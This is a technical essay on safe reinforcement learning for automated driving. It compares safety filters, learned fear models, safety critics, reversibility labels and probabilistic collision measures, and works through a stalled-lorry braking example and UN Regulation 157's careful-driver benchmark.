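Even a perfect constraint does not determine how the car should drive when no crash is inevitable. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) study a filter that overrides exactly those actions that could take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. They prove that a policy trained with this filter never fails, even during training, and that an optimal policy in the filtered environment, run with the same filter, gets as much reward as the best policy that is always safe. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks,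 they observed no violations during training, and the final policies performed as well as or better than unfiltered ones.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that training starts in a safe state. It also requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero, which a car in traffic cannot achieve if any contact counts as failure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot rule out being hit by one of them, whatever it does.

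Within the safe set, the theorem leaves the ranking of states entirely to the reward. Like the penalty bound of Thomas and colleagues, it therefore gives a policy rewarded for speed no reason to keep a margin. If such a policy approaches the stalled lorry at 20 m/s, the car doesn't brake until it is 25 metres away. If its brakes are 10 per cent weaker than the filter assumes, it hits the lorry at 6 m/s. An engineer can move the boundary outwards, as RSS does, but the policy has the same incentive to drive up to the new boundary. With both cars at 20 m/s, for example, the RSS formula accepts gaps of both 44 and 100 metres.

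The filter can also keep the network from learning to brake. In Oh and colleagues' setup, the policy is rewarded for the action the filter carries out, not the one the policy proposed. At 25 metres, a network that proposes full speed gets the same reward as one that proposes full braking, because the car brakes in both cases. A network that proposes full speed there is safe with the filter but may crash without it. Oh and colleagues recommend using the same filter in training and on the road.

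A planner needs a graded measure as well as a boundary to rank the permitted states. Bekris describes a "region of near-collision", the states from which the robot will crash unless it acts within a set time. Some planners avoid these states where they can, but don't forbid them. If the set time were half a second, the region in front of the lorry would extend from 25 to 35 metres.

*DualShield* (2026) derives both the measure and the boundary from a single function computed in advance by reachability analysis. The function is positive where safety can be guaranteed and negative where it no longer can. While the planner refines a trajectory, a soft penalty based on this function steers it towards safer states. A shield then enforces the boundary as a hard constraint. The paper keeps the shield because a planner with only the soft penalty may still trade some safety for performance.

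## The case for learning which states are dangerous

The shield in *DualShield* and the distances in RSS both depend on a model of the car and the traffic that an engineer has to supply. Another approach does without most of that model. The engineer labels only crashes, which people can identify reliably, and a network learns from experience which states tend to come before them. This helps because nobody can list the states that lead to a crash for every speed, road surface and driver. The network's estimate can also reflect wet roads and parked vans, which the usual formulas leave out, as long as they occur in the training data and the network can observe them.

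### Fatal, supercritical, critical and safe

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, made this argument for industrial plants, where a learning controller must not break the machine while it tries things out. They write that engineers can hardly specify a measure of safety in advance, so the controller has to learn one from data. The engineer supplies only a threshold τ for the reward. A transition, meaning one step from a state to the next, is fatal if its reward is below τ. They then sort the states into three classes:

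- A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never follows.
- It is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state.
- It is safe if it is neither.

If crashes are the fatal transitions and an action in a given state always has the same result, the supercritical states are the inevitable-collision states. If outcomes are random, more states are supercritical, because even a one-in-a-million crash risk that no policy can remove is enough. By that standard, almost every state on a public road would qualify.

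Whether a state is classed as safe or critical depends on which actions are available, whereas whether it is a precursor state depends on which actions the policy takes. In the stalled-lorry example, a car travelling at 20 m/s and making ten decisions a second covers two metres per step. Only gaps between 25 and about 27 metres are critical, because one more step at full speed from there makes the crash unavoidable. The 60-metre state is safe by this definition, although the late braker crashes from it.

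Ordinary reinforcement learning computes Q(s, a), the expected sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Hans and colleagues replace the sum with the worst single reward still to come:

Q_min(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ r(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q_min(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ ranges over the states that may follow. The inner minimum is the lower of the next step's reward and the worst reward after it, assuming the controller picks the action a′ that makes that worst reward as high as possible. A controller that maximises Q_min gives up any amount of output to avoid one fatal step. The equation has no discount factor, so a fatal reward a hundred steps away counts as much as one on the next step. It also does not account for how likely each outcome is, so it is better suited to controlling a turbine than to driving on a motorway.

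### A turbine that earns well before it fails

Their test is a simplified gas turbine with two state variables, fuel f and "humming" h, a vibration that can damage the combustion chamber. At each step the controller lowers fuel by 0.05, keeps it or raises it by 0.05, within the range from 0 to 1. The new humming is 2fh or f/5, whichever is larger, where f is the new fuel level and h the old humming. The reward, computed from the new values of both, is

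r = 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)²

and anything below −1 is fatal. Suppose the turbine arrives at fuel 0.9 and humming 4.0. The table follows it from there.

| Step | Action | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrival | | 0.90 | 4.00 | 2.66 |
| first | increase | 0.95 | 7.60 | 1.41 |
| first | keep | 0.90 | 7.20 | 1.27 |
| first | decrease | 0.85 | 6.80 | 1.13 |
| second | decrease, then decrease again | 0.80 | 10.88 | −2.04 |

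The last row shows the best of the nine possible pairs of actions, so a fatal reward follows within two steps whatever the controller does. Yet the reward on arrival is more than twice the optimal policy's average of 1.166 per step. The reward on the first step is also misleading, because the action with the highest reward produces the most humming.

Humming grows whenever fuel is above 0.5. The controller needs eight steps to bring fuel down from 0.9 to 0.5, and humming grows almost tenfold in that time. The delay works like a car's stopping distance. At fuel 0.9, the turbine can recover only if humming is below about 0.73. With humming at 0.8, the reward on arrival is 3.22, within 0.01 of the reward at the boundary, but a fatal reward follows by the seventh step. A designer looking only at the current reward would see no sign of the boundary.

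Hans and colleagues had the controller explore outwards from a safe starting point. Before trying an action, it estimated the lowest reward that would follow if a cautious backup policy took over afterwards. Neither of their two experiments produced a fatal transition. With the best learning method, the data from either experiment was enough to find a policy that matched the optimal average of 1.166.

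One of the two experiments used a simple hand-written rule as its backup policy, and the other used a policy that the system learned from 324 recorded transitions. The learned policy was less safe, and with it the controller rejected actions sooner than necessary and explored a smaller area. The turbine's physics were the same in both cases, so some states looked dangerous only because the backup policy handled them badly.

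### Intrinsic fear

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, give another reason to learn danger separately. They worked with deep Q-networks, which estimate Q with a neural network trained on a store of recent experience. Once such a network has learned to avoid crashes, new experience contains hardly any, and the old crashes eventually drop out of the store. The network then forgets what it learned from them and starts crashing again. Lipton and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians every so often to remember to avoid them. They say that a larger penalty does not solve this, because the penalty disappears from the data along with the crashes.

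Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which they train as follows.

1. When a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm puts the last k states before it into a danger store. The number k is the fear radius.
2. It puts the earlier states of that episode, and states from episodes without a catastrophe, into a safe store.
3. The fear model learns to tell the two apart from batches that contain equal numbers of each. Its output F(s) lies between 0 and 1.
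4. The Q-network trains towards a target reduced by λF(s′), where s′ is the next state and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty.

The danger store is never emptied, so the fear model continues to train on old catastrophes. Lipton and colleagues also show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, training with a perfect fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. This guarantee is strong only when the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. With λ = 40, the value they used in one task, an ε of 1 per cent allows a loss of 0.4. In ordinary driving, a car is close to other vehicles much more often than that.

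They compared the method with an ordinary deep Q-network on five tasks and counted each lost life in the three Atari games as a catastrophe.

| Task | Fear radius | Result with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker, walking on a hill with a cliff | 5 steps | no more falls after at most 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole, balancing a pole on a cart | 20 steps | far better than the ordinary network |
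| Seaquest | 5 steps | higher score, about as many lives lost |
| Asteroids | 5 steps | higher score, fewer lives lost |
| Freeway, crossing a road | 5 steps | learned to score; the ordinary network never did |

In Adventure Seeker, the reward rises with height up to the edge of a cliff. The ordinary network first learned to stay back from the edge, but later it always walked uphill. Replaying the stored catastrophes more often did not prevent this, which suggests that the earlier danger states mattered as well as the stored falls. In Seaquest, however, the fear penalty did not make the player safer, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that the policy gave up lives to score more points.

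### What the fear label marks

The label records how soon a catastrophe followed, not whether the player could still have prevented it. Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius in Cart-Pole. In the runs that went badly, the fear model signalled danger for exactly the five moves before the pole fell, when the player could no longer save it. They conclude more generally that when the radius is too small, the model marks only states from which the catastrophe is inevitable, and the penalty does not seem to help.

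The same thing can happen with the stalled lorry. The late braker passes the 60-metre mark 34 steps before contact, and the crash is unavoidable for roughly the last 16 of those steps. A radius of ten steps would label only unavoidable states, while a radius of 34 would give the same label to all the states, including the 18 or so in which braking could still prevent the crash. No single radius suits every speed either, because the label is in effect a TTC threshold, though it uses the car's actual motion instead of assuming constant speed.

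Keeping old catastrophes also has a drawback. If the late braker learns to brake early, its old 60-metre states stay in the danger store, so the fear model may keep penalising them even though they are now harmless. New successful drives add the same states to the safe store, which weakens the effect but may not remove it.

F(s) is also not a true probability, because half of every training batch comes from the danger store. If only 1 per cent of all states belong in that store, a state with a 1 per cent chance of being followed by a catastrophe gets an F of about 0.5. Engineers can still use F to rank states, but they can't read a crash rate from it.

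On the successful Cart-Pole runs, the fear model often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that these intermediate values helped. *SIGN* (2025), a study of drones that navigate by camera, found that with crash labels alone, the predicted collision probability did not change smoothly with distance. Training on an equal mixture of crash labels and "soft" labels calculated from measured depth worked better, but it reintroduced a designer's distance measure, which the method was meant to avoid.

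Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to teach an agent fear without any catastrophe during its own training. They gave a memory network 38 short image sequences that approach a fatal place in a simulated street scene and 38 that don't. The agent then lost reward whenever the similarity between its recent movements and the dangerous sequences exceeded a threshold. An episode lasted at most 150 steps and ended early if the agent died.

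| Fear threshold | Average episode length |
|---|---|
| no fear | 115 steps |
| 0.25 | 129 steps |
| 0.60 | 135 steps |
| 0.95 | 108 steps |

Low and middle thresholds made the agent more cautious, while a threshold of 0.95 made it take more risks and produced the highest single score of the three. But the average task reward was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that starts from a known good policy. The agents that survived longest had hardly learned the task, so although the threshold changes behaviour, the results don't show that fear produces a useful policy.

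A fourth agent compared single images instead of sequences and lasted only 61 steps. Its penalty applied almost everywhere, so dying early reduced the total. A driving policy could likewise learn to crash early if it cannot escape a danger penalty, unless the penalty for crashing is larger than the total it would receive by driving on.

### Safety critics

A safety critic replaces the fixed radius with a recursive estimate. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, give the formula and credit it to a 2020 paper by Srinivasan and colleagues:

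Q_safe(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ_safe · E[V_safe(s′)]

The signal c(s) is 1 if the state is unsafe, which here means the car has crashed, and 0 otherwise. V_safe(s′) is Q_safe in the next state, averaged over the actions the policy would choose there, and E averages over the possible next states. The estimate is therefore 1 after a crash, and otherwise the next state's value multiplied by γ_safe, the critic's own discount factor. A network can learn this from single steps, so nobody has to decide how many states before a crash to label.

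The discount factor still determines how far back the danger reaches. The table shows the critic's value when a crash is certain.

| Steps until the crash | γ_safe = 0.99 | γ_safe = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.005 |

At ten steps a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 steps to stop. If an engineer treats values above 0.5 as dangerous, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a warning 68 steps before a certain crash, but a factor of 0.9 gives one only six steps before. Six steps is 0.6 seconds, and a car still travelling at 20 m/s can no longer avoid the lorry by then. The value also mixes probability with delay. With a factor of 0.9, a value of 0.07 can mean a certain crash in 25 steps or a 7 per cent chance of one now.

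Honari and colleagues use the critic to scale the reward. In the simplest case, they multiply a positive reward by one minus the critic's value, so progress in a state with a value of 0.78 earns 22 per cent of its usual reward. A crash incurs the penalty from Thomas and colleagues' lemma. The formula also multiplies negative rewards by the critic's value, so ordinary penalties, such as one for discomfort, would vanish in a state with no risk. In seven simulated robot tasks, none of which involved traffic, the method had fewer failures than six other methods, or about as many, and earned competitive rewards. Honari and colleagues also describe other methods that use a critic to reject risky actions or to hand control to a backup policy.

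### Danger that moves with the policy

A safety critic predicts crashes under the current policy, so its value for the same state can fall from near 1 to 0 as the policy changes during training, even though the road and the brakes stay the same. The table gives the correct values for the two networks that approach the lorry at 20 m/s, with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Gap | Can braking avert the crash? | Late braker | Early braker |
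|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | yes | 0.71 | 0 |
| 30 m | yes | 0.83 | 0 |
| 20 m | no | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The 60-metre and 30-metre states are precursors only for the late braker, so the critic's values for them differ between the two networks. The 20-metre state has the same value for both, because both brake fully there and crash anyway.

Honari and colleagues prove the general version of the last row for worlds in which every inevitable crash comes within H* steps. Once a crash is inevitable, the critic's value is at least γ_safe^H* whatever the policy does. They give no similar bound for safe states, because a policy may choose unsafe actions there. A high value, like the late braker's 0.83 at 30 metres, therefore doesn't show that a crash is inevitable, though a value near zero can rule one out.

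Estimating the inevitable set requires a recursion that uses the best possible next action instead of the policy's own. Hans and colleagues' equation and Tan and colleagues' optimal value function both do this. The value function gives one point for every step without a failure. Tan and colleagues prove that a learned estimate of it can still separate recoverable from irrecoverable states if its error is below γ^H/(2(1 − γ)) everywhere, where H is the longest time an inevitable failure can take. With H = 25, that allows an error of 39 points on a scale of 100 if γ is 0.99, but only 0.36 points on a scale of 10 if γ is 0.9.

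A network that drives well may still estimate danger badly. Tan and colleagues trained ordinary Q-networks on Cart-Pole until they scored 493 points on average, while networks whose output was limited to its possible range scored 500. The value functions of the ordinary networks met the conditions for a reliable safety boundary in only 48 per cent of the states tested, compared with 75 per cent for the limited networks. A competent policy rarely visits dangerous states, so its value function gets little data about them. Tan and colleagues also started training episodes from more varied states and trained the network directly on states known to be failures.

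When the policy changes, a safety critic needs data from the new policy, but an accurate estimate of the inevitable set stays valid until the car, the road or the behaviour of other traffic changes. The safety critic is needed to train the policy, and the estimate of the inevitable set is needed to decide whether to prepare for impact.

### Labels for the point of no return

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) uses labels for whether a robot can still recover, instead of how soon it will fail. Its method, PAINT, is for robots that get stuck, for example after pushing an object off a table. A person labels states as reversible or irreversible, but doesn't have to label the whole recording, because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible and every state before a reversible one is reversible. The person labels the middle state, then the middle of whichever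 half contains the change, and so on. A recording of 500 steps needs about nine labels.

| Task | States to label | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with trenches | 200,000 | 3,260 |
| Running robot that can fall on its back | 3 million | 8,748 on average |

PAINT trains a classifier on labels that say whether a state is reversible. Two robot-arm tasks needed 1,021 and 2,083 labels. The classifier estimates the probability that a new state is reversible, and the robot asks for help when that probability falls below one half. Across the arm tasks and a task with a running robot, PAINT needed fewer interventions than most earlier methods.

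The policy receives its penalty when it enters an irreversible state, rather than at the later failure. In the lemma of Thomas and colleagues, the required penalty is large because it is discounted over the steps between entering that state and the failure. Without that delay, the penalty only has to be slightly worse than the lowest ordinary reward.

The same search would work on a recorded crash. Once a collision is inevitable it stays inevitable, so judging about six of the late braker's 34 steps would be enough to find the boundary. These judgements are difficult. A person can see that a robot is lying on its back, but judging whether a car could still have stopped requires knowledge of its brakes, the road and the other drivers. A simulator can test this by trying escape manoeuvres from each state, but doing so brings back some of the modelling.

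Xie and colleagues' classifier also mistakenly marked nearly everything off the route to the goal in the maze as irreversible, including areas the robot could leave. The mistake helped in the maze because it kept the robot on the route. A car that treated every unfamiliar but recoverable state as irreversible would have trouble with detours.

### Critics in learned driving

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CorrectionPlanner*, trained a critic for a driving policy that plans half a second of movement at a time. The critic learns from the policy's own simulated drives to predict whether a collision will follow within a set number of steps. If it predicts one, the policy proposes another movement, taking into account those already rejected. This reduced the policy's collision rate from 2.20 to 1.68 per cent in the Waymax simulator, with other cars that react, and from 2.45 to 2.04 per cent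 on nuPlan. Drawing new proposals without using the rejected ones reduced the Waymax rate only to 2.09 per cent at best.

Guo and colleagues also varied the threshold at which the critic rejects a movement. The table shows the results when the policy may correct itself up to five times per step. Precision is the share of alarms that were followed by a collision, recall is the share of collisions that the critic predicted, and progress is relative to the human driver in the recording.

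| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Warning before collision | Collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21% | 93% | 3.7 s | 1.47% | 77.5% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 74% | 2.1 s | 1.68% | 94.2% |
| 0.80 | 87% | 31% | about 1 s | 2.00% | 94.7% |

The strictest threshold produces the most accurate alarms, but they are the least useful because a one-second warning often comes too late for braking to help. At 0.70 the warning leaves plenty of time, but four out of five alarms are false and the car makes nearly a fifth less progress. The results differ so much between 0.70 and 0.80 that an engineer would have to retune the threshold whenever the critic changed.

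Corrections can also spoil the critic's future training data. If a correction prevents a crash, the drive is recorded as safe. A critic retrained on such drives could learn that the state before the correction was harmless, which is true only while the correction remains in use.

*SARAD* (2026) uses a learned predictor as a separate safety layer that decides when to intervene. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters estimates the collision probability of each proposed action. When the probability exceeds a threshold, the system switches to fixed rules written by people, such as emergency braking or keeping a minimum distance.

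### Near misses and human takeovers

Real cars crash too rarely to supply many labels, so some researchers learn from near misses. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) trains a risk score on simulated accidents and applies it to near misses and to the plans of four driving models. The score and the collision rate agreed on the two safest models but ranked the other two in opposite orders. The score may detect risk that the collision rate misses, but with only 13 to 15 clips per model, one collision more or less could also change the order.

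A human takeover identifies a dangerous state without requiring a crash. *TakeAD* (2025) produces takeovers automatically. An expert policy runs alongside the learned one in closed-loop driving and takes control when certain conditions hold. The learned policy is trained first to imitate the expert's recoveries, then to prefer the expert's choices to its own. The method therefore treats a state as dangerous when it meets the takeover conditions, which may happen earlier or later than the point where danger actually begins.

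Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used 11,162 driver takeovers recorded in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. They point out that drivers sometimes intervene late or unnecessarily, so a network that imitates the recordings directly may learn to react late or unlearn a manoeuvre that was fine. Many of the takeovers also had little to do with collisions. Navigation accounted for 35.8 per cent, lane changes for 33.5 per cent and obstacle avoidance for 22.3 per cent.

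The method treats the six seconds before each takeover as suspect, much like a fear radius, but does not assume that every plan in that period was wrong. It builds alternatives by moving the driver's correction up to 2.5 seconds earlier and by varying the model's own plans. A scoring network learns to rate the recorded path below the alternatives during those six seconds, and to favour paths close to the recorded driving at other times. The method replaces a recorded path only if an alternative scores clearly higher, then trains the driving model on the resulting paths.

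Ren and colleagues tested the models in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The deployed model got through 70.9 per cent of them, direct imitation raised this to 75.3 per cent and their method to 81.6 per cent. The other road users followed their recorded paths and could not react, so the rates on real roads may differ.

The success rate was higher when the method could move the correction earlier. It was 75.3 per cent with shifts of up to half a second, 75.9 per cent with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, and 81.5 per cent with the full range of 2.5 seconds. In many of these scenes, the useful decision apparently came well before the driver took over. Replacing more of the recorded driving did not help. The selective version replaced 34 per cent of the recorded paths in the six seconds before a takeover. A version without the time window and the score margin replaced 78 per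 cent, and its success rate was two percentage points lower.

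## Avoidable under which assumptions

In the stalled-lorry example, the last chance to avoid a crash is at 25 metres. This assumes that the car brakes at 8 m/s² without delay and cannot swerve, and that the lorry does not move. Changing any of these assumptions changes the distance. Two engineers who use the same definition of an inevitable-collision state can therefore disagree about whether a particular car is in one.

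### What the car can do

A reaction delay moves the boundary between avoidable and inevitable crashes outwards, because the car keeps its speed until it reacts. At 20 m/s, each tenth of a second of delay adds two metres to the stopping distance. A computer that responds in 0.1 seconds needs 27 metres to stop for the lorry and a person who takes a second needs 45, so from 30 metres away only the computer can avoid the crash.

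Allowing the car to steer moves the boundary of unavoidable collisions closer to the lorry. A car modelled as a point that can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s² needs about 0.8 seconds to move 2.5 metres to the side, whatever its speed. At 20 m/s it covers 16 metres in that time, so from 20 metres away it can still pass the lorry if the next lane is free. At 40 m/s, swerving takes 32 metres and stopping takes 100, so steering helps most at high speed. A real car needs somewhat longer because it has to turn before it moves sideways.

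Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car approaching a T-junction blocked by a lorry. They tried 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision (TTC) on a high-grip road. Emergency braking alone avoided the collision in 45 per cent of them, and steering strategies avoided it in 81 per cent. In more than a third of the combinations, then, the crash was inevitable only if the car could not steer. These shares depend on the speeds and TTCs simulated, so they don't describe emergencies in general.

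In *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions*, Arab, Khaleghi and colleagues (2024) reserve aggressive evasive driving for situations in which a severe loss is inevitable with any gentler manoeuvre. "Inevitable" here is relative to a particular list of manoeuvres.

Road grip limits both braking and steering, and a car that uses all its grip to brake has none left to steer. Braking becomes too late at a TTC of v/(2μg), where v is the car's speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. The table gives this TTC for a car at 20 m/s, using the friction values from the T-junction simulations.

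| Surface | μ | TTC at the boundary | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 1.0 | 1.0 s | 20 m |
| wet | 0.65 | 1.6 s | 31 m |
| snow | 0.35 | 2.9 s | 58 m |
| ice | 0.15 | 6.8 s | 136 m |

At 60 metres from the lorry, the car can brake to a stop with plenty of room on a dry road and two metres to spare on snow, but on ice it can no longer stop in time. Even with steering, Arab and colleagues found no manoeuvre that avoided the collision at any speed they tested, from 30 to 72 km/h, when the time to collision was one second and the friction coefficient μ was below 0.3.

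A short look-ahead makes the boundary appear closer to the lorry than it is. A car that brakes fully from 16 metres away hits the lorry after one second, so a search that looks only one second ahead reports that the car can avoid a collision from any larger gap, even though it needs 25 metres to stop. A longer look-ahead corrects this, but the engineer must then predict everyone else's movements further ahead.

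### What other road users do

Suppose two cars drive side by side on a motorway at the same speed, 1.5 metres apart, and the first car has a crash barrier on its other side. If the neighbour suddenly steers towards it with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², they touch in less than 0.9 seconds. Even if the first car brakes at 8 m/s² from the same instant, it needs 1.1 seconds to drop back by one 5-metre car length. If the engineer assumes that the neighbour may swerve like this, the first car cannot guarantee its safety. If the neighbour is assumed to keep its speed and heading, the first car can stay there indefinitely. If the neighbour is assumed to cooperate, both cars stay safe even when one drifts a little, because the other makes room.

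Nearly every car in dense traffic has a neighbour that could hit it, so most states there count as unsafe under worst-case assumptions. A planner that avoided these states could hardly use a busy motorway. Althoff and colleagues describe the same problem in crowds, where a robot that avoids every possible inevitable-collision state has to stop and wait too often.

Relying on a prediction has the opposite fault. Suppose the neighbour has only begun to steer and is moving sideways at 0.2 m/s. If it kept that speed, contact would be 7.5 seconds away and the state would look harmless. If it is accelerating sideways at 1 m/s², contact is about 1.5 seconds away, and the first car can drop back in time only if it brakes within the next 0.4 seconds. A policy that relies on the constant-speed prediction won't do that, so it misses this precursor state. RSS takes a middle course by assuming behaviour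 that is bad but within stated limits.

### Cars that nobody can see

At a blind junction, the engineer must also make assumptions about vehicles that may not exist. In *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020) place an imaginary car in each crossing lane, where the sensors' view ends, and assume it is travelling at the speed limit. The automated car is safe with respect to another vehicle if it can stop before the area where their paths cross, or leave that area before the other vehicle arrives.

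Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and the view ends 40 metres from the crossing area. An imaginary car at the edge of the view, travelling at the limit, would arrive in 2.9 seconds. An automated car starting from rest at 1.5 m/s², the acceleration that Kamran and colleagues assume, needs about 3.7 seconds to cover the ten metres required to clear the area, so it has to wait. If the view extends to 70 metres, the imaginary car takes 5 seconds and the automated car can cross. The visible traffic, and therefore any TTC computed from it, is the same in both cases.

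Kamran and colleagues tested a rule-based policy that moved only when this worst case carried no risk. With a sensor range of 40 metres, it failed because no movement was ever guaranteed to be safe. Their learned policy did get across. Its reward weighted risk at 0.8 and speed at 0.2, which allowed some risk in return for progress. Even the rule-based policy didn't fully guarantee safety, since a hidden driver can exceed the speed limit.

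### A probability instead of a yes or no

Althoff and colleagues proposed probabilistic collision states in 2010 as a way out of this choice. Instead of asking whether every plan leads to a crash, they ask how likely a crash is under the best plan. Let pᵢ(k, ũ) be the probability that the robot, following plan ũ, does not hit object i during time interval k. The probability they assign to a state s is

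PCS(s) = 1 − max over ũ of ∏ₖ minᵢ pᵢ(k, ũ)

For each interval, the formula uses the probability of missing the object that the robot is most likely to hit. It multiplies these probabilities over all the intervals and uses the plan with the highest product. If everyone's future path is known, each probability is 0 or 1 and PCS equals 1 exactly in the inevitable-collision states, so the older definition is a special case.

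Althoff and colleagues model the behaviour of other moving obstacles as a probability distribution. Passive obstacles ignore the robot, while active ones try to avoid it with an effort that varies from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. In one simulated scene with three moving obstacles, the collision probability was 40 per cent if they were passive and 18 per cent if they were active. The comparison was repeated in groups of 100 random scenes at eight distances, and in the group with the largest effect, cooperation reduced the risk by 48 per cent on average. The obstacles are never hostile, so these figures leave out the worst case.

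When the obstacles' paths are known, one plan that avoids them all proves that a state is not an inevitable-collision state. A PCS of 5 per cent gives no such guarantee, because it depends on the motion model, here constant acceleration with normally distributed errors. If people turn more sharply than the model predicts, the method gives no bound on the error in that figure.

Even with a correct motion model, the figure can be too low or too high. Althoff and colleagues call it a lower bound because it counts only the riskiest object in each interval. If three pedestrians each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being hit in the same interval, the true risk is 27 per cent, but the formula gives 10. They chose a lower bound because an upper bound would break the link with inevitable-collision states. But multiplying across intervals treats them as independent, which can make the figure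 too high. If there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody is standing in the robot's way for five intervals, the formula gives 41 per cent instead of 10.

A safety guarantee needs an estimate of collision probability that is never too low. In *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual method may underestimate the risk and gives a different answer each time, because it draws random positions for the other vehicle and counts the collisions. They cover the outlines of both vehicles with slightly larger circles, so their estimate errs on the high side. The guarantee still depends on the predicted distribution of the other vehicle's positions being correct, and they describe that prediction as the largest source of uncertainty.

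Someone also has to decide what probability of a crash is acceptable. A car with a 1 per cent risk of crashing at each of 100 independent crossings has a 63 per cent chance of crashing at least once.

A probabilistic method can still distinguish avoidable from unavoidable crashes. Mazouchi, Nageshrao and Modares (2021), in *A Risk-Averse Preview-based Q-Learning Algorithm*, divide the road ahead into cells and predict which ones other vehicles may occupy. A cell is high-risk if there is a significant chance that the car's emergency mode cannot prevent a crash from there. It is low-risk if the emergency mode can prevent a crash, but only through a maneuver such as hard braking or a sudden change of direction. High-risk cells carry a larger penalty. A single collision probability could be the same for both kinds of cell.

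### Testing risk measures with hindsight

The effect of these assumptions can be measured after a trip, because the other vehicles' paths are then on record. Yan and colleagues, who also used this method to analyse the Ann Arbor roundabout crash, applied it to 5,050 simulated trips. Each trip covered 400 metres of a three-lane motorway, and 50 ended in a crash. They modelled the surrounding drivers on recorded driving and made some of them adversarial to produce crashes more efficiently. The mix of crash types matched American accident statistics.

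Every tenth of a second, a solver searches for an escape that keeps the car clear of the others' recorded paths for two seconds. If there is none, the collision is unavoidable at that moment and a risk measure should have raised an alarm. On a trip without a crash, every alarm counts as false.

Yan and colleagues scored three measures by precision and recall, using these unavoidable moments instead of collisions as the ground truth. They varied the alarm threshold for each measure and plotted the results as curves, but did not include a table of values.

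| Measure | Assumption about others | Assumption about the car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | the vehicle ahead keeps its speed and heading | does not react | weakest overall |
| PEGASUS Criticality Metric | all keep their speed and heading | takes the best evasive action | higher recall than TTC at similar precision |
| Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric | one vehicle makes the worst possible move | takes the best evasive action | highest recall, generally lower precision |

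The failures follow from the measures' assumptions. The worst-case measure raised a false alarm when the car overtook a vehicle that stayed in its own lane, because it allowed for that vehicle swerving across. The PEGASUS measure missed a crash in which another car cut in more sharply than its current heading implied. None of the three measures flagged another crash, in which two vehicles moved into the same lane. The worst-case measure missed it because it represents each vehicle by a single circle, and the corners of the two cars touched while the circles were still apart.

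Recall fell for all three measures when Yan and colleagues required the alarm half a second or a second before the collision became unavoidable. But the precision of the worst-case measure rose, because some of its alarms were useful warnings that had come too early to count as correct in the first test.

Hindsight makes the "unavoidable" label stricter than it would be for a driver. The solver can plan to steer into a gap that will open in the next lane in one second, but a driver who can't foresee the gap may already have lost the last usable chance to avoid a collision. The label is also delayed by the two-second limit and because the solver doesn't have to stay on the road, though Yan and colleagues say that requirement is easy to add.

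Assuming that other vehicles' paths stay fixed can cause errors in either direction. If the car had swerved, another driver might have braked to let it in, so a crash labeled "unavoidable" might have been avoidable. That driver might instead have moved into the gap and blocked the escape, in which case the label "avoidable" could be wrong. Yan and colleagues assume that other vehicles don't respond to the car within the two seconds.

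The label is least informative about precursor states. If a car follows too closely for an entire trip but is lucky, the trip contains no unavoidable moments, so a measure that warns about the driving loses precision. Yan and colleagues exclude near misses because they are hard to define objectively. Their test therefore shows which measures detect the last moment before a crash becomes certain, and it would penalise a measure that correctly detected every precursor.

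### The careful driver in a UN regulation

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway without constant supervision. Its standard for many situations is what a "competent and careful human driver" could achieve. In the 2021 text, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, one condition for a vehicle cutting in is that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The regulation's guidance originally included one computer model of the careful driver, and a later amendment added a second. If a model driver avoids the crash in a simulated scenario, the guidance treats that crash as preventable.

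Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe two such models. The first uses fixed thresholds. Its simulated driver starts to perceive a cut-in when the other vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to move to the brake. The driver then brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds, and reaches full deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6 seconds.

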